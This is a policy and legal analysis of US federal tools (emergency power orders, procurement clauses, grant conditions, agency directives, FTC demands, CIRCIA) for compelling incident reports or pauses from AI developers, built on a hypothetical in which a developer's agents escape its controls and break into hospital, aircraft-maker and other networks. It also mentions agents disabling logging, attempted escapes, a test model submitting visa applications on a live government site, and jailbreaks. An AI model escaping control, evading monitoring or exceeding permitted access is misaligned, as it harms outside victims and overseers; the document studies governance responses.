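Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the energy secretary used during California's energy crisis in 2001, has become one of the country's most frequently used emergency powers. Between 2000 and June 2025, the Department of Energy invoked it for 20 events, 11 of which involved weather. From May 2025 to early April 2026, it issued 43 orders and extensions, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

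Some of these orders applied to data centers. On January 24, 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* allowed ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to make data centers and other large customers run their backup generators, but only as a last resort, just before or during forced power cuts. Two days later the department gave Duke Energy the same authority in the Carolinas, and the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records a matching order for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Neither ERCOT nor PJM asked data centers to start their generators during the storm, according to Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*.

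PJM obtained another such order during a hot spell in May. UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power* reported that a further order ran until October 16.

The orders are meant to free electricity for other users while the data centers keep working. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) quotes PJM's request for authority to have data centers rely on their own generators "rather than grid power". None of the orders requires anyone to compute less. The statute refers to the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity but not its use.

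The secretary would need an emergency in the supply of electricity before using "delivery" to order the local utility to send the data center's electricity elsewhere and so stop the training run. A recent ruling makes it harder to interpret that condition broadly. On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the department's first order to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its retirement date, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). The court found no emergency of the kind the statute requires and called section 202(c) a "limited backstop mechanism". If a general worry about future power supplies was not enough, a dangerous AI model on a grid with plenty of power would not be either. The department still relies on the section and issued a new order for the same plant on November 14.

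In a real shortage, the grid operator could move the developer's data center onto its own generators, and the run would continue if they could carry the full load. The January and May orders exempted generators that serve critical needs, including those at defense and homeland security facilities. If some of the chips were doing defensive work for the Department of Homeland Security, the cloud provider might ask for that exemption.

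Texas has gone further than the federal government. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets rules for customers that draw 75 megawatts or more at one site. Those that connect to the grid after December 31, 2025 must arrange for their utility to be able to cut their load when ERCOT orders forced power cuts. The law exempts some critical customers.

If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the developer's 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts. A new Texas site holding all of them would be well above the threshold, but four equal sites would each draw 37.5 megawatts and fall below it. A power cut would pause the run only briefly. Developers save a model's progress at regular intervals, so the run would lose little more than the hours without power and could restart as soon as the grid recovered, whether or not anyone had checked that the new model was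 safe.

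## Attaching conditions to contracts and funding

A government that lacks the power to stop a training run can still get it through a contract. A developer that sells a model to the Pentagon could agree to report incidents within 24 hours, pause a run on request and hold 20,000 chips ready for defensive work. Those terms would meet all the demands in the running example without an emergency declaration or a foreign culprit. But the developer has to agree to them, preferably before it loses control of its agents.

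When the government buys something, the agency can negotiate contract terms connected to the purchase, and the president can set terms for every agency at once. But conditions on grants generally have to come from Congress.

### Purchases and the Procurement Act

The president's authority over contract terms comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act, whose purpose is an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts have generally upheld contract conditions if the president's order has a "reasonably close nexus" to that purpose. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, applied a similar test to President Carter's wage and price guidelines, which were meant to fight inflation across the whole economy. The court let him impose the guidelines on companies with large federal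 contracts because lower prices would also save the government money.

The Institute expects courts would uphold an order putting safety conditions in all AI-related federal contracts. The government could do this by adding a clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its rulebook for purchasing. The regulation already requires sellers of refrigerators and air conditioners to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. The Institute's most ambitious version of the clause would bar contractors from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe.

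The contractor vaccine mandate suggests more caution. In September 2021 President Biden used the Procurement Act to require federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, reasoning that healthier workers would make contracts cheaper and more reliable. Federal appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld injunctions against it. In their view, the president's power to manage purchasing did not extend to the health of contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden, but it vacated its decision as moot after he ended the mandate in May 2023.

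A clause about the security of a model the government is buying is much more closely related to purchasing than a vaccination rule is. The connection weakens if the clause covers every model the company trains, including models that no agency will ever use. A pause clause would therefore be easier to defend if the new model were due to replace one the government already uses.

The Trump administration also uses contracts to enforce employment policies. Its order on diversity programs has survived a court challenge for now, according to *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026). The False Claims Act (FCA) lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. A developer that falsely certified that it had reported all its incidents could face a far larger penalty than the DPA's $10,000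 fine.

Defense contracts already include a clause that requires contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident that affects a system holding sensitive defense information. Contractors must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and pass the same duty on to subcontractors. The clause would be of limited use in the running example because it covers incidents on the contractor's own systems. If the agents broke into an aircraft manufacturer's network, the manufacturer might have to report the intrusion, but the developer whose agents did it might not, unless its own defense systems were also affected.

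### Grants, Medicare and broadband money

The Constitution gives the power to spend to Congress, so an agency needs a statute that allows it to attach conditions to a grant. Conditions on money for states face further limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that these conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. In 2012 it held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, typically more than a tenth of a state's budget, to make them expand the program.

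Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, shows that conditions can work when the statute is clear and the recipient depends on the money. In September 2020 the government made daily reporting of COVID-19 data a condition of hospitals' participation in the program. The following month Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, said that 86% of hospitals were reporting every day and 98% at least once a week. The condition was not hospitals' only reason to report, since the government had also used their data to decide where to send remdesivir, then a scarce drug.

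Hospitals that persistently failed to report faced expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid, which together pay for about two-fifths of American hospital care. Expulsion could close a hospital in the middle of a pandemic, so officials planned about 14 weeks of warnings first. A 24-hour reporting duty for AI developers would need a smaller penalty that officials could impose sooner.

The vaccine condition for health workers had a similar basis. In January 2022, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Biden v. Missouri* to let the government enforce the condition while lawsuits continued. The rule required vaccination at facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money and covered about 10 million workers. The majority relied on a statute that lets the health secretary set conditions necessary for patients' health and safety. On the same day, the Court blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for large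 employers, which rested on a workplace safety law.

No statute gives an agency comparable authority over AI developers, and no federal program pays for two-fifths of their work. Title III of the DPA may be the nearest substitute. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could write tracking or licensing conditions into Title III contracts. For example, if a Title III loan helped build a data center, the contract could reserve a share of the center's chips for emergencies. The government would need money in the DPA fund, and the conditions could bind only companies that accepted that money.

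Conditions on grants can also influence companies that receive no grant. Under Executive Order 14110, scientists with federal research funding were to follow a framework that encouraged DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers. A similar condition could require universities to spend grant money only with cloud providers that report AI incidents. But universities buy far less computing power than frontier developers, so a large provider might choose to lose their business rather than report incidents.

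Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, uses federal money to discourage states from regulating AI. It directs the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to deny states with such laws part of their broadband funding. That part is the money left over after states have paid to build networks under a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021. The order also tells other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.

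A state that sued would have a strong argument that Congress never authorized the condition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium on state AI laws that its sponsors had tied to broadband money. This resembles the steel seizure case, in which Congress had considered and rejected the power Truman later claimed. An argument that the order coerces states would be weaker, because the leftover broadband money matters much less to them than Medicaid.

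The order could also complicate a later demand for incident reports. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a developer resisting a federal demand could cite that passage against the government.

### Proposed clauses for AI contractors

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on September 29, 2026 to put incident reporting into the Pentagon's largest AI contracts. The Vanguard USA reports that the bill, S. 5601, would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They would also have to meet one of two conditions:

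- the company and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract;
- the company uses a model from a developer that did.

These contractors would have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of any incident or development that presents an acute national security risk. They would also have to report thefts, sabotage and unauthorized access affecting their models, describe their security measures in their bids, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. The secretary of defense would have seven days to forward an urgent notice to the armed services committees.

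The 72-hour duty would apply to the developer in the running example if it had large enough contracts. Agents inside several outside networks could well present an acute national security risk, even if nobody had tampered with the model. The government would still receive the report two days later than it wanted. The duty would also cover a company that resold the developer's model, but that company might not know about the incident unless its own contract required the developer to disclose it.

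S. 5601 was still in committee when The Vanguard USA reported on it in October. If it is enacted, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules. The House has considered related proposals for the annual defense bill. One would create a program for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents within the Defense Department, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would bar the department from signing, renewing or extending a contract that involves AI unless the contractor supplies an AI "bill of materials" and can update it within 48 hours of a request.

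### The exclusion of Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested what a buyer can do when a supplier refuses its terms. Anthropic kept its usage limits even after Hegseth threatened to use the DPA. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

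Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims in an August 27 decision, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. One of the statutes, section 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also held that the section did not let Hegseth order defense contractors to boycott the company in their other business.

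Lin drew much of her evidence from the government's own conduct. In the memorandum justifying the designation, an official complained of Anthropic's hostility "through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official told the company they were "very close" to a deal. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and did not order it to keep buying from Anthropic.

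The Pentagon won in the other court, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could qualify. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected the free speech claim. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

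The courts applied different statutes and also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The appeals court was more concerned that Anthropic could build restrictions into the next version. It cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

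Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Anthropic argued similarly in asking the full court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The company filed the request on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December.

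For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The ruling would be a doubtful precedent for punishing a developer that refused an incident-reporting clause. The majority worried that Anthropic could change what Claude would do for the military, and refusing to send reports does not change how a model works. The Pentagon could decline to buy the model instead, which would be much easier to defend.

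### How strong the leverage is

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported from a November 2026 securities filing that the company's revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion. The agreement would therefore have supplied at most

$25 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.15%

of that quarter's revenue. The company was smaller in February, when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but the sum was minor even then.

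Exclusion threatened to cost Anthropic far more than losing the agreement itself. The company told Lin's court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". A $3 billion loss, for example, would have been 30 times the agreement's annual value. But the estimate assumed that Anthropic would lose its business with both federal agencies and defense contractors, and Lin struck down the boycott that made the threat so broad. When the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused in April to suspend the narrower designation, it called the financial risk "relatively contained".

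Lin's ruling also casts doubt on a suggestion from the Institute for Law & AI that the government could extend its safety conditions to developers it has no contracts with by forbidding its contractors to deal with companies that ignore those conditions. The Institute thought this would probably survive in court. Such a rule now looks safer if it covers only the contractor's government work and is based on a published regulation rather than an announcement about one company.

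Whether the money is enough depends on what the government asks for. An incident report costs a developer some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment, so even a modest contract could buy one. A pause costs much more. At the illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $3 = $100.8 million.

That is about the most Anthropic could have earned from its agreement in a year. The developer could reduce the cost by using the chips for other work, but it might also fall behind its rivals. A company with a $100 million contract would probably accept a reporting clause but either refuse a pause clause or ask to be paid for it.

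The government's leverage also depends on how badly it needs the product. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and in May the department announced agreements with eight other companies. Yet in April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. In the running example, the government might need the developer to help find the flaws its agents exploited, which would make it harder to cut the developer off.

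Another weakness is that a reporting clause has to be in the contract before the emergency, because the government can normally change a commercial contract's terms only with the contractor's written agreement. If the clause became standard a month after a two-year contract began, it might not apply to that contractor for another 23 months. The government could end the contract early and offer a new one, but a developer in the middle of an incident would have little reason to sign quickly.

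The First Amendment limits what the government can demand in return for contracts and funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide which activities to pay for, but it could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the program. A clause requiring private, factual reports about a model the government uses is therefore much safer legally than one requiring the developer to endorse a policy or stop criticizing it. If the developer refuses the clause, officials should record why they need the reports and leave the developer's public statements out of the file.

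## Agency standards and emergency orders

A contract clause binds only a developer that has signed it, but an agency with the necessary statutory authority can impose the same duty on a developer that refuses, sometimes within days. The federal agencies that have published the most on AI incidents lack that authority.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards that are voluntary for private companies. Its AI center works with developers by agreement. In May 2026 Commerce announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Developers could legally have declined to sign. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets security requirements for military and intelligence computers, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure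 Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but neither can tell a private company how to train a model.

The agencies that can give companies orders mostly supervise one kind of activity, such as running pipelines, making cars or employing people. Congress has not made any of them responsible for frontier AI.

### Voluntary review and the September accord

The executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests for identifying models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers of those models may then give the government up to 30 days' access before release (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Two days after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he thought the companies had all agreed to this, naming OpenAI,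 Anthropic and Google (Military Times, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026).

Because the order disclaims mandatory licensing, a developer that released a model without waiting would face no penalty under it. The review also comes just before release, so it would not catch agents that escape while a developer is still training a model or using it only internally.

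On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the term that President Trump that day ordered agencies to use for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. None of the four requires a company to tell the government about an incident. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

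The signatories of the AI accord are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3 they agreed with officials to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The demand for immediate disclosure

Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Within days, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Its leaders also said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence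 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The published accounts of the demand mention no statute, no way of checking compliance and no penalty. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This implies that the law did not already require such reporting.

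The four leaders' own offices do not give them the missing power either. Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies and does not regulate American companies. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Michael can influence Pentagon contracts. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can demand information, but only through its own formal process. Section 705 of the DPA would be the most natural basis for the demand, but Commerce, which exercises that power, is not represented among the four leaders. The president could fix this with a short order telling Commerce to act. The June order would not prevent this, because a duty to report an incident afterwards is not a license.

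The task force assigned Michael to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* quotes the White House as calling these reports "early warnings and systemized notifications". The group has 120 days to finish its work. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that period began when its charter was adopted on October 15, which would make the deadline February 12, 2027.

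Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5 to coordinate criminal and civil cases, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But prosecutors must show that the developer broke a law. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, which does not describe a developer whose agents broke in against instructions. Keeping quiet about the intrusion is not normally a federal crime in itself.

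Knowingly making a false statement to a federal official on a material matter is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Officials can therefore benefit from sending a developer specific written questions, even though no statute backs Michael's process. The developer may decline to answer, but it risks prosecution if it knowingly gives a false answer.

### What the October guidance asks for

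On October 16, the day after the task force met, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

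The guidance clearly applies to the intrusions in the running example. It would have the developer preserve the model's weights and logs, shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials they had obtained. The developer should restart the agents only after checking that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the reporting steps, under which the developer should notify the organizations whose systems the agents entered, make any reports the law already requires, and then voluntarily tell NIST's AI center and the NSA what the agents did and why.

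The guidance also advises developers to assess the risk before each training run, and to start or resume the run only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. This is the closest any current federal document comes to the pause the government wants, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

The guidance and the task force's demand cover different events. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while the guidance deals with a model that crosses a boundary by itself. A company could follow the guidance fully and still not report a theft of its model weights, which the task force would want to know about.

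NIST plans to revise its general handbook on responding to computer incidents, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plan follows a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard becomes legally binding when someone with authority adopts it, and the quickest way to do that is usually through a contract. Defense contractors must follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive federal information on private computers because a Pentagon contract clause requires it. A clause could cite the October guidance in the same way, but it would need to be more exact than the guidance. A phrase such as "rapidly block" gives engineers a goal but sets no time limit that a court could enforce.

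A regulation can also cite a standard, but the agency must already have power over the subject, because citing a NIST standard adds technical detail without expanding the agency's jurisdiction. The regulation normally adopts a particular edition, so when NIST revises the standard, the old version stays binding until the agency amends the rule. This is a drawback in a field where the agencies themselves expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

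Settlements have turned good practice into enforceable duties for many technology companies. After the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of misleading users about its security, Zoom agreed to a 2021 order that required a security program, outside assessments every two years and notice to the FTC of data breaches. A company that violates such an order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. However, each settlement binds only one company, and the FTC must first accuse that company.

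Finally, a court can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether AI developers acted reasonably. In the running example, a hospital suing the developer would ask why it had not paused similar agents when three federal agencies recommended it. The developer could reply that the document is expressly voluntary, and a jury would decide how much that mattered. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor has also pointed to existing product-liability law as a way to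 hold developers accountable.

Some states have made the link explicit. A 2025 Texas AI law gives companies a defense in certain cases if they discovered the violation themselves and substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks. This doesn't help an official who needs a report within a day, because lawsuits take years.

### Making a rule quickly

An agency with power over a subject normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones, and wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. This often takes more than a year. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal agencies, lets an agency skip these steps for "good cause" when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but the agency must explain its reasons in the rule.

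Agencies often use this exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and take comments afterwards. GAO found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 such rules in GAO's sample, but never responded to the comments on 26 of them.

Courts read narrowly the exception that lets an agency issue a rule without first taking public comments. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted it for rules that let officials revoke the licenses of pilots who posed a security threat, because of the danger of another attack like that of September 11, 2001. In 2012 the same court rejected it for a rule that mainly protected one engine maker from the consequences of missing an emissions standard. A reporting rule issued while AI agents were moving through hospital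 networks would look more like the first case. But an agency that has known of the danger for months will find it hard to explain why it had no time for comments. If the task force uses its full 120 days and an agency then issues an emergency rule on the same facts, a developer's lawyers will argue that the agency had time to take comments.

Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations issued under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act and requires a comment period of at least 30 days. An official can waive that period if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable, provided the rule is temporary and the public can comment before it becomes permanent. In such circumstances, Commerce could issue a temporary incident-reporting rule under section 705 on the day it finished drafting, as long as the DPA was in force and the rule served one of the act's purposes.

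### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

Congress has also let some agencies issue orders without rulemaking. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Its statute requires it to issue a security directive without notice or comment when the directive is needed immediately to protect transportation security. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

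On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the East Coast's fuel, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations across the Southeast ran dry. Until then TSA had relied on voluntary security guidelines. On May 27, 20 days after the attack, it ordered the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to do three things:

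- report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours;
- name a security coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour;
- compare their defenses with the voluntary guidelines within 30 days and report the gaps.

The board ratified the directive in July. That month TSA issued a second one that required specific protective measures, and operators complained that some of them did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines. In 2022 TSA lengthened the reporting deadline to 24 hours and rewrote the second directive to focus on results, which gave operators more choice of method. It kept renewing both directives and did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. The first directive shows that a large company can meet a 24-hour reporting deadline, and the second suggests that officials should expect to revise technical requirements they write in a hurry.

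### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The nearest American precedent for an AI incident-reporting duty is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It went to 108 companies that made or operated cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. If the system had been in use within 30 seconds of a serious crash, the company had to report the crash within one day of learning about it and update the report ten days later. For fully automated systems, companies also had to report lesser crashes every month. Companies that failed to comply faced penalties of up to about $23,000 a day, capped at roughly $115 million.

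NHTSA used its power to investigate safety defects, which expressly allows it to order manufacturers to file reports. It did not first need to show that any car was defective.

In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Nobody had collected the number of miles driven with each system, so the counts could not show which system was safer. An AI reporting rule would have the same bias, because the developer that monitors its agents most closely would report the most incidents.

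NHTSA did enforce the order. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025. Companies now have five days rather than one to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance merely because a vehicle was towed. The agency could make these changes without a new rulemaking. This flexibility helps a regulator that is still learning what to ask, but it also lets a later administration weaken the reporting duty just as easily.

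### The vaccine-or-test rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication if workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents, or from new hazards. On November 5, 2021, OSHA used this power to require employers with at least 100 workers to make their workers either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million people. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *NFIB v. OSHA* to suspend the rule, and OSHA withdrew it that month.

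The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general. Because people could also catch the virus at home, at school and at sporting events, the majority did not consider it an occupational danger in most jobs. It accepted that OSHA could regulate special risks, such as those in laboratories that study the virus. OSHA had issued only nine emergency standards before the pandemic, none nearly as broad. Companies had challenged six of them, and only one of those six had survived in full. The three dissenters answered that the virus was plainly a harmful agent and that it spread readily in shared indoor workplaces, even if it also spread elsewhere.

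The appeals court that first blocked the rule also noted that OSHA had spent nearly two months responding to an emergency that was by then almost two years old.

No court set aside the pipeline directives or the crash order, and their legal footing explains much of the difference from the vaccine rule. Congress had described in statute the tool each agency used, and had expressly let TSA skip notice and comment. Each agency was also addressing a danger within the industry it supervised. Each order covered about a hundred companies that the agency already regulated, and mostly required them to provide information. Politics probably helped too. A pipeline company that sued over a 12-hour reporting deadline weeks after the Colonial shutdown would have won little sympathy, whereas dozens of states and business groups were eager to fight the vaccine rule.

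An AI order modeled on these two would need an equally specific statute, and no such statute covers most AI incidents. If the agents in the running example entered a pipeline company's control system, TSA could require the company to report it, but would have much weaker authority to demand information from the developer. OSHA could perhaps protect the developer's own staff from a dangerous machine, but a court that would not let it regulate a virus outside the workplace would be very unlikely to let it regulate attacks on other people's networks.

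### The cyber incident reporting law

Congress has passed one general incident-reporting law for private companies that run critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires them to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organizations, but it missed its October 2025 statutory deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The rule still appears to be pending, so an official should check its status before citing CIRCIA in a demand.

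A frontier developer would probably count as a covered company, since the proposal includes all but small businesses in the information technology sector. An AI incident is harder to fit under CIRCIA, which protects the victim's systems and has the victim do the reporting. The law also excludes events that threatened a system but did not compromise it. The table compares the proposed rule with the October guidance.

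| Event | Reportable under CIRCIA as proposed? | Covered by the October definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's agents disrupt a power company's network | Yes, by the power company; probably not by the developer | Yes, a control incident |
| A foreign actor steals model weights | Yes, by the developer, if the loss is substantial | No, because no agent acted on its own |
| An agent disables logging inside the developer's cluster | Arguable; depends on the harm to the system | Yes, if the action is significant |
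| An agent tries to escape and the controls hold | No | Probably a near-miss |
| A user jailbreaks a model to design a pathogen | No | No, because the user directed it |

The last row is a gap in both. The task force's demand would fill it, if it had any legal force.

If a company does not report an incident, CISA can ask for information, issue a subpoena after 72 hours, and refer the case to the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. This process is too slow for the first days of an emergency. The law does reward reporting by generally barring the government from using a company's report as the basis for a regulatory penalty against it.

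The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately shields companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share data about threats. Industry groups say the Treasury's new AI clearinghouse for software flaws depends on that protection. Congress has extended the act only until the current stopgap funding ends in December, according to Federal News Network. The act would more clearly cover a description of the flaws that the agents exploited than an explanation of why the model disobeyed.

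### The FTC's power to demand answers

The Institute for Law & AI lists the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing authorities over frontier AI. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is the most useful of these for learning about incidents, because it lets the commission order companies to answer questions in writing and under oath. The commission can use it without an emergency, a link to national defense or any suspicion that the company has broken the law.

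The Federal Trade Commission has already used its power to demand information from AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships within 45 days, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots, including how the companies test them for harm to children. The same power would cover an order about AI agents that had broken into outside networks.

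The commission designed these studies for policy work, and they can take years. It sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. A company that ignores an order owes a penalty of a few hundred dollars a day, but only after 30 days' notice. The commission can ask a court to compel an answer, but in the first week that is no faster than enforcing a DPA subpoena.

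The commission deliberately chose nine companies because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies. If a request lacks the required approval, the government may not penalize anyone for ignoring it. The regulations presume that questions to most of an industry reach the limit of ten, so officials cannot assume that frontier AI is exempt because it has so few companies. The budget office can grant emergency approval within days, so officials should send the request for approval with the first draft of the questions.

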